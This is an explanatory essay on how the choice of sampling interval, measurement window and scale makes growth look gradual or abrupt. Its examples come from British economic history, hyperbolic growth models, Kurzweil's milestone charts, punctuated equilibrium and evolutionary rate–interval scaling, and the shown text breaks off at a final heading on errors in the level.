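# How the choice of time scale makes growth look smooth or abrupt

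## Growth rates, doubling times and measurement windows

Growth can look gradual or sudden depending on the time span over which it is measured. This matters in economic history, where scholars disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution broke with the past, and in the debate over how abruptly AI might advance. It also matters in biology, where evolution looks far faster over decades than over millions of years. Anyone using data to study these questions has to choose how often to sample it and over how long a span to compute a rate, and these choices can change the answer.

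British income per head shows the effect in ordinary numbers. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives average yearly growth rates of GDP per head (the economy's output divided by its population) for periods of roughly ten to fifty years, going back to the thirteenth century. Multiplied out into whole centuries, they come to approximately this:

| Century | Average growth per year | Growth over the century |
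|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth | 0.03% | 3% |
| Seventeenth | 0.3% | 40% |
| Eighteenth | 0.3% | 35% |
| Nineteenth | 0.7% | 105% |
| Twentieth | 1.5% | 330% |

The figures cover England up to 1700, Great Britain up to 1870 and the United Kingdom after that. The yearly column shows little change. The rate rose by about 1.2 percentage points between the eighteenth century and the twentieth, which is less than it fell between 1995–2007 (2.4% a year) and 2007–2018 (0.3%). The century column shows an abrupt rise, with the twentieth century's gain more than nine times the eighteenth's. Both columns contain the same information, but compounding over a hundred years turns a small difference in the yearly rate into a very large difference in the total.

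Clark, in *Growth or stagnation?*, disputes the early part of this record. Broadberry's figures rest on a fourfold rise in farm output between 1270 and 1870, but Clark argues from four tests that output must have grown much less. One test is whether the harvest of 1300 offered enough work for the whole labour force. If he is right, the early rows need revising, and the contrast with the twentieth century is probably larger.

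### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

A level is the amount of something at a date, such as income per head in 1800. A growth rate is the speed at which the level changes in proportion to its own size. The most convenient version for comparing periods is the log growth rate. If the level is y1 at date t1 and y2 at date t2, then

g = ln(y2/y1) / (t2 − t1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A problem set from the University of Siegen applies the formula to Bangladesh, whose GDP per head grew at 1.81% a year between 1959 and 2019. Over sixty years that adds up to 60 × 0.0181 = 1.086, and e to the power 1.086 is 2.96, so income per head almost tripled.

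At a steady log growth rate g, a quantity doubles every ln 2/g years, or about 0.693/g. Bangladesh's rate gives a doubling time of 38 years. Britain's 0.48% for 1700–1870 gives about 144 years, and the 0.18% that Broadberry finds for England from the 1270s to 1700 gives 385. Doubling times are easier to picture than percentages, but when growth is slow, a small error in the rate changes them a lot. The doubling time is 693 years at 0.1% and 347 years at 0.2%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in a medieval growth rate can shift it by centuries.

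The log growth rate over a long period is the plain average of the log rates over the equal parts that make it up. Ordinary percentages lack this property. A 10% rise and a 10% fall average to zero, but together they leave a quantity 1% below where it started. Because log rates average in this way, a century's growth rate can go up either because the good years got better or because the bad years became rarer. Broadberry thinks the second mattered more in Britain, where years of shrinking income became fewer and milder after 1700. A century can therefore have a high growth rate without any year of unusually fast growth.

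Statistical agencies also use other formulas. The World Bank lists three principal methods: least squares, exponential endpoint and geometric endpoint. The exponential endpoint rate is the log growth rate defined above. The geometric endpoint rate uses the same two observations but compounds once a year, which gives Bangladesh a rate of 1.83% instead of 1.81%. UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*, the notes to a statistical handbook from the UN's trade and development body, explains that the least-squares rate comes from a line fitted through the logarithms of every observation in the period. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different growth rates for the same country and dates.

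### Linear and logarithmic scales

Equal distances on a linear vertical scale represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic scale, which economists also call a ratio scale, they represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 on a log scale therefore takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles at a steady pace appears as a straight line on a log scale, and the line's slope is the growth rate. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, an economics textbook unit, compares a quantity that doubles every decade with one that quadruples every decade. Both lines are straight, and the second is twice as steep.

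The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) graphs gross world product, the output of the whole human economy, in three ways. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars) to about $74 trillion in 2019. On linear axes, the curve is flat for almost its whole length and then nearly vertical. With a log scale for output, it still bends upward, whereas a constant growth rate would produce a straight line. The third graph also puts time on a log scale, counting the years back from 2047. The points then fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

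All three graphs show the same data, but the third graph's scale also affects how the growth looks. Its horizontal axis gives the period from 100 to 10 years before 2047 as much width as the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before, which spreads out the recent surge and compresses the long, slow part. Roodman also took the year 2047 from a model he had fitted to the same series, and counting back from a date chosen that way helps to straighten the line.

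### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The straight line on Roodman's second graph and the straight line on his third stand for two kinds of growth, and one equation covers both:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the log growth rate at a given moment, y is the level, s is a positive constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. When B is 0, g stays equal to s and growth is exponential. When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with the level and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes 1/2^B as long as the one before. In the table, the hyperbolic case uses B = 1, and both quantities take 100 years to double the first time.

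| Doubling | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 100 years | 100 years |
| From 2 to 4 | 100 years | 50 years |
| From 4 to 8 | 100 years | 25 years |

The next doublings in the hyperbolic column take 12.5 years, then 6.25, and the total never passes 200 years no matter how many are added. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 200 years, so the level becomes infinite at year 200. In general, this happens 1/(B·g) years from now, where g is the current growth rate. In the table's example, B is 1 and the growth rate starts at 0.5% a year, which gives 1/0.005 = 200 years. An exponential quantity also grows without limit, but it is finite at every date.

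Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart early on. During the first ten years of the hyperbolic example, the growth rate rises from 0.50% to 0.53% a year, a change that ordinary fluctuations would hide. An observer with only a decade of early data would report steady exponential growth, and would be nearly correct for that decade. Between years 175 and 190, the rate rises from 4% to 10% a year.

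In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made the best-known hyperbolic forecast, which was at least half a joke. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it until population became infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman recounts that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time he wrote. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, also finds hyperbolic population growth only up to the 1970s. He pairs it with "quadratic-hyperbolic" growth of world GDP, which corresponds to B = 1/2 in the equation above. So a hyperbola can describe thousands of years fairly well and still fail as a forecast. Roodman interprets an infinity as the point where an equation has left the range in which it is accurate. For example, new techniques take time to spread,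 and that delay alone would keep output finite.

### Sampling interval and measurement window

The sampling interval is the time between consecutive observations in a series. The measurement window is the period over which someone calculates a growth rate or fits a trend. People often confuse the two, which is easy to do with old records. If historians have one estimate for 1500 and the next for 1600, a century is both the sampling interval and the shortest window they can use.

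A finer series lets the two come apart. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product at Market Prices in the United Kingdom* (2017), from the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives seasonally adjusted output for every quarter from 1955. In millions of 2013 pounds, the first nine values are 107,263, 107,398, 109,591, 109,050, 110,201, 109,919, 109,859, 110,336 and 112,513. They run from the first quarter of 1955 to the first quarter of 1957, and the endpoint formula gives these log growth rates:

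| Sampling interval | Measurement window | Log growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Two years, from early 1955 | 2.4% |
| One year | Two years, from early 1955 | 2.4% |
| One quarter | One year, from early 1955 | 2.7% |
| One quarter | Half a year, from early 1955 | 4.3% |

The first two rows change the sampling interval within the same window. The growth rate stays the same because it depends only on the first and last values, but the path between them looks different. Output falls in three of the eight quarterly steps, while sampling only the first quarter of each year shows two clear rises and no falls. The last two rows keep every quarterly observation and shorten the window, which nearly doubles the rate. The rate also depends on the starting quarter, and a one-year window beginning in the third quarter of 1955 gives just 0.2%.

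A growth rate fitted by least squares depends on both the measurement window and the interval between values, although the analyst can still set the two independently. The two-year growth rate is 1.9% when fitted to all nine quarterly values and 2.4% when fitted to the three yearly values.

Long historical series make the problem worse because their sampling interval changes. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. Over the full 12,000 years, gross world product grew at an average log rate of about 0.09% a year. Between 2000 and 2019 it doubled, which is a rate of 3.6% a year. Much of that fortyfold gap is surely real, but it compares an average over 12,000 years with an average over 19. Nobody can check whether growth surged during some 19-year stretch of the Neolithic, because no figures exist at that resolution.

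Resolution can also change as scholars do more work. According to Our World in Data (2025), the Maddison dataset of historical incomes originally held 158 observations for the years before 1820, and its 2023 edition holds close to 2,800. Many of these are indirect estimates from wages and the size of towns, so the gain in information is smaller than the count suggests. Even so, it may now be possible to trace how incomes rose between two distant dates that previously had no observations between them.

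The choice of window matters even with annual data, such as Broadberry's estimates of English and British income per head, which begin in 1270. Growth averaged 0.18% a year up to 1700 and 0.48% from then to 1870, which looks like a clear acceleration. When the same estimates are divided into half-centuries, however, the fastest growth before 1870 came between the 1650s and 1700, at 0.82% a year. Growth in the half-century after the Black Death, at 0.76%, also slightly exceeded the 0.74% of the first half of the nineteenth century. Population fell in both of the earlier periods but grew by 1.34% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, so total output grew far faster then. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a much sharper break in total output than in income per head.

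In arguments about very long-run growth, the time window and the quantity measured tend to change together. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Roodman's work, notes in a report that GDP per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while gross world product has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Both statements can be true. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) asks whether the long record is better seen as exponential growth with occasional step changes in the rate or as growth that keeps speeding up. The answer may depend on the window, as may many smaller claims about jumps and accelerations, so it is worth checking whether each claim holds at other time scales.

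## Why one curve looks smooth on a fine grid and abrupt on a coarse one

Many changes start slowly, speed up and then level off, which gives their graph the shape of a stretched S. One such rise is enough to show how a long sampling interval can turn a slow climb into a jump. The usual equation for it is the logistic curve:

L(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/s))

L is the share of the total change that has happened by time t, with t counted from the midpoint of the rise, where L is one half. Going from 10% to 90% of the change takes about 4.4 times s, the time constant in years. If s is 10 years, that is about 44 years.

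### How much of a rise fits between two observations

Suppose someone observes the process every D years. The curve is steepest at its midpoint and symmetric around it, so the interval that captures the most change starts D/2 years before the midpoint and ends D/2 years after it. The share of the change inside that interval is

L(D/2) − L(−D/2) = tanh(D/4s)

By symmetry, L(−D/2) equals 1 − L(D/2). The difference is therefore 2L(D/2) − 1, which is another way of writing the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. For small x, tanh(x) is nearly x itself, and once x passes 2 it is nearly 1. With s = 10 years, the formula gives:

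| Sampling interval (D) | D/4s | Largest share of the change in one interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 24% |
| 22 years | 0.55 | 50% |
| 50 years | 1.25 | 85% |
| 100 years | 2.5 | 99% |

Yearly figures never differ from one year to the next by more than a fortieth of the total change. If there is only one figure per century, the record may show no change and then the whole rise between two neighbouring observations. How abrupt the rise looks depends only on the ratio of D to s, so a rise with s = 1,000 years, which takes about 4,400 years to get from 10% to 90%, looks the same century by century as the 44-year rise looks year by year.

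A long interval contains the maximum share shown in the table only if it is centered on the midpoint of the rise. Suppose the midpoint falls in 1850 and historians have figures for 1700, 1800 and 1900. The rise is 0.7% complete in 1800 and 99.3% complete in 1900, so nearly all of it occurs in the nineteenth century. If the midpoint falls in 1820, 12% of the rise occurs in the eighteenth century and 88% in the nineteenth. If it falls in 1800, half occurs in each century, and the rise looks like a steady advance over 200 years, although four-fifths of it took 44 years.

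On a grid of decades, it hardly matters where the boundaries fall. The decade with the most change contains 24% of the total change if the curve's midpoint falls in the middle of that decade, and 23% if it falls on a boundary. The placement of boundaries matters more when the interval is long compared with the rise, and the start dates of calendar centuries are unrelated to anything historians measure.

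### Century averages of a growth rate

The curve can also describe a growth rate. Suppose an economy's log growth rate climbs from 0.1% to 2% a year along the 44-year curve, roughly the shift from near-stagnation to modern growth debated in histories of the Industrial Revolution. The rate rises by no more than about 0.05 percentage points in any single year, which would be too little to notice in real data. In the British quarterly figures for the 1950s, starting a one-year window six months later was enough to change the growth rate by 2.5 points.

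Century averages make the same curve look abrupt. If a century boundary falls at the midpoint, growth averages about 0.23% a year in the century before it and 1.87% in the century after, and a historian with only these two averages would have good reason to report a revolution. The lower figure comes from averaging L over the hundred years before the midpoint, which gives (s/100) × ln 2, or 0.069, so the average growth rate in that century is only 6.9% of the way from 0.1% to 2%. Income grows by 26% over the earlier century and multiplies by about 6.5 over the later one.

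Moving the boundary changes the result again:

| Where the midpoint falls | Successive century averages, per year |
|---|---|
| On a century boundary | 0.10%, 0.23%, 1.87%, 2.00% |
| In the middle of a century | 0.10%, 1.05%, 2.00% |

Single readings and averages depend in opposite ways on where the rise falls within a century. Readings taken once a century show the biggest jump when the rise sits in the middle of a century. Century averages show two equal steps in that case, because the middle century mixes slow years with fast ones. Their biggest jump appears when the boundary between two centuries cuts the rise in half. So it helps to check whether a historical series gives values at particular dates or averages over periods. Decade averages of the same growth rate never differ by more than about 0.46 points from one decade to the next.

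### Small jumps that add up to a smooth line

A coarse grid can also make a jumpy process look smooth. Suppose progress consists of equal steps that arrive at random, independently of one another, with n expected in each measurement window. The number of steps in a window then has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √n, so the typical variation relative to the mean is √n/n, or 1/√n. At four steps a year this gives:

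| Measurement window | Expected steps | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 50% |
| One decade | 40 | 16% |
| One century | 400 | 5% |

A monthly chart looks rougher still, with long standstills between sudden jumps, because about 72% of months contain no step. A chart of decades is close to a straight line. This assumes that the steps are independent and similar in size. If one step makes another more likely, the steps bunch together and the variation is larger than 1/√n. If a few steps are much bigger than the rest, a decade that contains one will still stand out.

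Computing may be a real example. The inventor Ray Kurzweil writes on the website Edge that when a chart of computing includes more individual devices, it shows a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology. Vacuum tubes improved until engineers could not shrink them further, and then transistors took over. Kurzweil holds that these curves add up to one continuing exponential. For that to be true, a new technology must take over each time an old one reaches its limit, and the smooth trend so far does not guarantee that this will happen again.

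An average over a long period can hide a jump. If a quantity doubles in one year and stays flat for the other nine years of a decade, its average log growth rate is ln 2/10, or 6.9% a year. Over a century, the same doubling averages 0.69% a year, almost exactly the growth rate of British income per head in the nineteenth century. The century average would be about the same if British income per head had doubled in a single year, but annual estimates rule that out.

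Richard Dawkins gives a comic example of this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). In the Exodus story, the Israelites took 40 years to travel about 200 miles, an average of 24 yards a day. They presumably camped for long periods and then moved on at an ordinary walking pace, rather than packing their tents every morning to move 24 yards.

On the same coarse grid, comparing one long interval with the next makes a 44-year rise look sudden, while dividing a change by the length of the interval makes a sudden doubling look slow.

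### The apparent knee of an exponential

On a linear scale, exponential growth seems to stay nearly flat and then turn sharply upward. Kurzweil has called the turning point the "knee of the curve" and said we are there now. A blogger objected in *Singularity is near* (2005) that exponential curves have no knee. Redrawing the curve at another scale moves the bend, which always appears near the right-hand edge, so whoever draws the chart will think it happened recently.

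For example, suppose a quantity grows at 2% a year and is plotted on a square chart whose vertical axis runs from zero to the final value. One reasonable definition of the knee is the point where the curve on the page becomes steeper than 45 degrees. If the chart covers W years and the growth rate is g, that point lies ln(gW)/g years before the right-hand edge.

| Dates shown | Apparent knee |
|---|---|
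| 1400–1900 | 1785 |
| 1500–2000 | 1885 |
| 1000–2000 | 1850 |
| 1800–2000 | 1931 |

The quantity grows at 2% every year. Extending the end of the chart from 1900 to 2000 at the same width moves the knee, the point where the line reaches 45 degrees, later by exactly a century. Adding earlier dates moves it back. A chart that covers less than 50 years has no knee because the line never gets that steep. The knee also disappears on a logarithmic vertical scale.

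In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil points out that a network growing from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million follows the same curve as when it was much smaller, but with far greater consequences. He is right that a smooth exponential can cross a threshold beyond which its effects are transformative. But the date of the crossing depends on where that threshold is, which can only be found from evidence about those effects, not by looking for a bend in the curve.

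### Milestones on a logarithmic time axis

Another kind of chart is meant to show acceleration across the whole history of life or even of the universe. It starts from a list of major events, such as the origin of life and the invention of writing, and plots the time between each event and the next. In Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", the horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades.

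Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, makes the most careful case that this acceleration is real. He takes a list that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil used, running from the formation of the Galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he turns each gap upside down, so that a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 events a year. He then fits this curve:

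rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The curve is hyperbolic, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.999), while the best exponential accounts for only 28%. Panov's own list, which he compiled from other sources and which begins with the origin of life, gives almost the same curve, with an infinity in about 2027. Korotayev notes the resemblance to von Foerster's equation for world population. He does not expect the rate of events to become infinite, and thinks it more likely that the 2020s mark an inflection point after which global evolution slows down.

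Critics reply that the choice of milestones alone could produce the line. For example, if the events on a list happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so the rate is exactly 2 divided by that age. Any list in which each milestone is half as old as the one before gives this result. A list very close to this pattern would produce the constant of 2.054 in Korotayev's equation, if each gap is dated by its opening event.

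Someone who picks about as many events from the last 1,000 years as from the 1,000 before that, and as many again from the 2,000 before those, will get a straight line whatever happened. People may pick events this way simply because they know more about recent history and draw finer distinctions within it, and because they cannot separate two events a century apart when both happened a billion years ago. The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* criticizes the curve for grouping the Cambrian Explosion with modern technology "as if these were all of a kind".

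Kevin Kelly goes too far when he argues on his blog, The Technium, that any graph of this kind with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at "now". Twenty milestones spaced evenly over ten billion years would give a flat line across most of the chart, so the slope does carry information about the list. Korotayev's very close fit cannot show whether the pattern in the list comes from history or from the person who made it, because either would produce a close fit. Panov's independent list helps a little, but two authors with similar educations could easily choose milestones in the same way.

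Kelly also reproduces a version of Kurzweil's chart in which the writer Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, about 30 years past where the original stopped. Kurzweil calls the extension "utterly invalid" because, in his view, a straight line on a logarithmic plot can be extended only when the time axis is linear. That seems correct, but it also means that nobody can use the milestone line as a forecast. Korotayev avoids part of the problem by estimating the date of the infinity from the data instead of counting back from the present. Even so, his oldest events barely affect the estimate. Moving the date by 50 years changes its distance from an event ten billion years ago by five parts in a billion, so the estimate depends on the last few milestones.

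A list of milestones compiled long ago would be a better test. If Korotayev's equation describes history, someone compiling a list around 1900 should have found that milestones near that date were typically about 63 years apart. A compiler who simply favoured recent events would have found gaps of a few years and an apparent singularity close to 1900. Measured series such as population and output are also better evidence, because nobody chooses which births or goods to count. These series show acceleration over thousands of years but cannot support a claim about billions of years.

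### Punctuated equilibrium

The best-known dispute about sampling and abruptness concerns fossils. A new species often appears in the rocks without any intermediates between it and its ancestors. Darwin blamed the imperfection of the geological record. In 1972, the paleontologists Eldredge and Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* that "many breaks in the fossil record are real", because species stay much the same for most of their history and new ones arise in rapid, infrequent episodes. They contrasted this with "phyletic gradualism", in which a whole population changes slowly and evenly into something else.

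Their argument started from Ernst Mayr's theory of speciation, which biologists already accepted. In that theory, a new species typically forms when a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its ancestors' range and evolves there until the two groups can no longer interbreed. This can be quick by geological standards. Donald Prothero, in *Punctuated Equilibrium at Twenty*, estimates a few hundred to a thousand years. Skepticblog's *Happy Darwin Day* (2012) gives a range of a few years to a few hundred, so short a time that the old species may lie in one layer of rock and the new one in the layer directly above. Dawkins's estimate is much longer, at tens or hundreds of thousands of years even for the rapid episodes.

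In their 1985 article *The Evolution of Darwinism*, the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins and the geneticist Francisco Ayala called the dispute over whether evolution is gradual or abrupt partly an artifact of time scales. They explained that successive rock layers may lie tens of thousands of years apart, so a change that took thousands of generations can appear instantaneous. Geneticists, meanwhile, call a change gradual if it takes 200 generations or more, because that is longer than almost any experiment. If a transition follows a logistic curve with a time constant of 10,000 years, up to 76% of it can fall between two layers 40,000 years apart, but at most about one part in 8,000 can fall within a five-year generation.

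Stebbins had earlier worked out an extreme example, which Dawkins retells. He imagined a mouse-sized animal in which selection favours larger individuals, but too slightly for anyone to measure in the field. At the resulting rate, the lineage would go from 40 grams to over 6,000,000 grams, the weight of an elephant, in about 12,000 generations, or 60,000 years at five years per generation.

The figures are consistent, and the growth is very slow. Weight multiplies by 150,000, which is about 17 doublings, so each doubling takes about 700 generations, or 3,500 years. The average increase is about 0.1% per generation, so a 40-gram animal would have offspring 0.04 grams heavier, and after 80 years the average would still be under 41 grams. At 0.02% a year, this growth is slower than that of English income per head in the sixteenth century. Yet 60,000 years is too short for ordinary geological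 dating to measure. Dawkins quotes Stebbins as saying that paleontologists regard the origin of a new kind of animal within 100,000 years as "sudden" or "instantaneous".

Stebbins's calculation is a hypothetical case of slow, uninterrupted selection. *Mouse to elephant?*, from the University of Bristol, gives a figure based on the fossil record of mammals that is 2,000 times as large, 24 million generations. His point about sampling still holds, because even a much smaller change over the same 60,000 years would be invisible to a biologist watching the animals and look abrupt to a paleontologist digging up their bones.

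Some of the disagreement came from the word "gradual". Theobald (2001), in *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, separates two meanings. Evolution is gradual in Darwin's sense if each generation differs only slightly from its parents, however quickly the changes accumulate, and gradual in the sense that Eldredge and Gould attacked if it proceeds at a slow and constant rate. Stebbins's lineage is gradual in both senses for 60,000 years. If it had then stopped changing for three million years, its whole history would have been gradual only in Darwin's sense, because its rate of change would have been far from constant. Gould and Eldredge wrote in 1977 that their theory involved no departure from Darwinian mechanisms.

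Time scale explains only part of the dispute, however, because some breaks would remain even in a perfect record with a fossil from every generation. Dawkins imagines shrews that cross a mountain range, evolve into a new species there and later return to replace their ancestors. Someone digging in the original territory would find the old species and then, abruptly, the new one, because the intermediate forms lived and died across the mountains. Sampling more often in the same place would not reveal them. This kind of break is much closer to what Eldredge and Gould meant by a real one.

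Their larger claims also need their own evidence. Dresow (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s*, traces how the theory grew after 1972. The paleontologist Steven Stanley argued in 1975 that large-scale trends depend on which species survive and multiply, and so have causes separate from natural selection within populations. Gould adopted and expanded this idea in 1977. Showing that a transition took 500 years or 50,000 does not settle whether Stanley was right.

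The long periods without change, which paleontologists call stasis, are also hard to explain by coarse sampling. If a species looks the same in layer after layer for millions of years, it has not changed steadily in one direction, although it may have varied back and forth between the layers. Stebbins and Ayala accepted that visible traits had been far more stable than mid-twentieth-century biologists had expected. They thought part of this stability might be misleading, because different parts of an animal evolve at different speeds and fossils preserve only some of them. The skeleton of *Archaeopteryx*, for example, was still reptilian when its feathers were already those of a bird. A lineage can therefore seem unchanged because its bones stay the same while features that are not preserved evolve.

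## Comparing rates measured over periods of different lengths

Suppose an economy grows at a log rate of 3% a year for 20 years and then at 30% a year for five. The logarithm of its output rises by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 in the slow period and by 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 in the fast one, for a total of 2.1. The average log growth rate over the 25 years is 8.4% a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 8.3 years.

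Log growth rates average correctly when each one counts in proportion to how long it lasted. Two simpler methods go badly wrong:

| Method | Growth per year | Doubling time | Implied growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the log rates by duration | 8.4% | 8.3 years | 8.2-fold |
| Average the two log rates equally | 16.5% | 4.2 years | 62-fold |
| Average the two doubling times equally | 5.5% | 12.7 years | 3.9-fold |

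An equal average of the rates overstates growth because it gives the five fast years the same weight as the 20 slow ones. Averaging the doubling times understates growth. The slow period's doubling time of 23.1 years dominates that average, although output did not double in that period and doubled more than twice in the fast one. Weighting the doubling times by years increases the error, giving an average of 18.9 years. It is safer to divide the 25 years by the total number of doublings, which is 3.03 in this case.

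Periods of unequal length are common in economic history. Broadberry's figures show growth of 0.18% a year in England for about 430 years, then 0.48% a year in Britain for 170 years. Growth over the whole 600 years averaged 0.27% a year, less than the 0.33% simple average of the two rates, because the slower period was longer.

### Sediment and fossils

Weighting by duration gives the right average for a whole period, but it does not make a five-year rate comparable with a 500-year rate. Geologists, for example, estimate how fast sediment builds up by dividing the thickness of a deposit by the time between its bottom and its top, and the rates get smaller as that time gets longer. They call this the Sadler effect, after Peter Sadler, who wrote about it in 1981. The 2026 preprint *Variability and scale-dependence in molecular evolution rate* gives the usual explanation that sediment arrives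 in episodes separated by gaps, with long gaps rarer than short ones.

For example, a hypothetical river delta receives sediment in only half the centuries of a millennium, half the decades of those centuries and half the years of those decades. Each active year adds 10 millimetres.

| Interval containing some sediment | Average rate per year |
|---|---|
| One year | 10 mm |
| One decade | 5 mm |
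| One century | 2.5 mm |
| One millennium | 1.25 mm |

The measured rate halves with each tenfold increase in the interval, although all four rows describe the same delta. Years picked at random would also average 1.25 millimetres, because seven years in eight add nothing. But geologists cannot pick years at random, since a year without sediment leaves no layer to measure. Short measurements therefore come only from active times, while long ones include the gaps between them.

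In 1983 the paleontologist Philip Gingerich reported a similar pattern in the evolution of animals. He gathered rates from sources ranging from laboratory experiments to fossils, measured over intervals that spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the highest rates came from the shortest intervals (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021, *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*). The tendency of rates to fall as the measurement interval lengthens is known as rate–interval scaling.

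Biologists express these rates in two units. A darwin is a change by a factor of e per million years, so it is a log growth rate with a longer unit of time. Growth of 1% a year equals 10,000 darwins. A haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals in the population differ.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed the darwin in 1949, found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins over intervals of 5 to 14 million years. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, estimates that animals typically change at 14,707 darwins when the interval is one year. That is more than 300,000 times as fast, but it amounts to a change of only about 1.5% in a year. If animals kept growing at that rate for a thousand years, they would become more than two million times as large.

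### The slope of rate on time

Part of the pattern follows from the definition of a rate as change divided by time. Suppose the typical change over an interval t grows as a power of t:

change = c·t^b

Dividing by t gives

rate = c·t^(b − 1)

On a graph with both axes logarithmic, change against time is then a straight line with slope b, and rate against time is a straight line with slope b − 1. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, derive the same result for scattered data:

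Cov(log rate, log time) = Cov(log change, log time) − Var(log time)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Dividing every term by Var(log time) turns both covariances into regression slopes and the last term into 1. The slope of log rate on log time is therefore always 1 less than the slope of log change on log time.

The table below shows what happens to a one-year rate of 1% when the interval is a century.

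| How the quantity changes | Slope of change on time | Slope of rate on time | Rate over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily in one direction | 1 | 0 | 1% a year |
| As a random walk | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.1% a year |
| Without accumulating | 0 | −1 | 0.01% a year |

In a random walk, each step goes up or down independently of the steps before it. Many steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time. If a quantity instead fluctuates around a fixed level, change doesn't accumulate, so two readings a century apart differ by about as much as two readings a year apart.

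A positive slope is possible only if change accelerates, as in hyperbolic growth. De Lisle and Svensson mention some evolutionary processes that could cause this, such as runaway sexual selection, but expect them to be too brief to affect rates over long periods.

Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, checked the three slopes with simulated lineages that changed by 0.1 standard deviations in every generation. The slope was 0 for a lineage that always changed in the same direction, −1 for one that reversed direction every generation, and −0.36 for one whose direction was random. The expected slope for the random lineage was −0.5, so the slope of a single random series can be misleading.

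He also calculated the slopes for a real experiment, in which the geneticist D. S. Falconer bred 18 lines of laboratory mice for 23 generations. Falconer selected six lines for large size and six for small size, and kept six as controls. The slopes were −0.24 for the large lines, −0.15 for the small lines and −0.84 for the controls. The slopes show that the selected mice changed almost steadily, while the controls mostly fluctuated.

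Gingerich's collection of published rates looks much more like the controls. He found a slope of −1.05 for short-term evolution in the field and laboratory and −1.02 for fossils. He attributes these slopes to limits on body form. The smallest mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, a range of roughly 100 standard deviations on a log scale. By his calculation, species changing at random by 0.1 standard deviations per generation would spread across this range in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time that modern groups of mammals have existed. After that, they could only move back and forth within the same limits.

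### Growth with a trend and random shocks

Modern economic output has no obvious limit of this kind, and its growth accumulates. Suppose log growth averages 2% a year, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over T years, the shocks partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average growth rate falls to 3/√T percentage points. The table also includes an economy with the same shocks but a trend of only 0.1%, a plausible figure for much of preindustrial history.

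| Interval | Trend of 2% a year | Trend of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 ± 3% | 0.1 ± 3% |
| One decade | 2 ± 0.95% | 0.1 ± 0.95% |
| One century | 2 ± 0.3% | 0.1 ± 0.3% |
| One millennium | 2 ± 0.09% | 0.1 ± 0.09% |

As the interval gets longer, the average growth rate stays the same, while the spread around it falls with a slope of −1/2. An analyst who uses every interval and keeps the plus and minus signs will therefore get the right average at any scale. Picking out the fastest period, or ignoring the signs as most studies of evolution do, gives higher rates over shorter intervals.

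With the 2% trend, for example, growth in the fastest year of a typical century is about 9.5%, while growth in the fastest century of a typical millennium is about 2.5% a year. Whatever causes growth, the fastest year is always at least as fast as the fastest century, because a century's log growth rate is the average of its hundred yearly rates, and at least one of those must equal or exceed the average. A recent year with faster growth than any century on record is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

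The trend outweighs the shocks once the number of years in the period exceeds the square of the ratio of shock size to trend. If annual shocks are typically 3%, this takes just over two years with a 2% trend but 900 years with a 0.1% trend. With the slower trend, output would shrink over more than a third of centuries, even though the trend was always upward. The growth rate for a single preindustrial century may therefore be a poor guide to long-run growth.

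These figures depend on the shocks being independent. If a bad harvest lowers output for one year and a normal harvest restores it the next, the shocks cancel faster than the square-root rule implies. If bad years tend to come in runs, the shocks cancel more slowly, and century averages vary more than the table shows.

### Errors in the level

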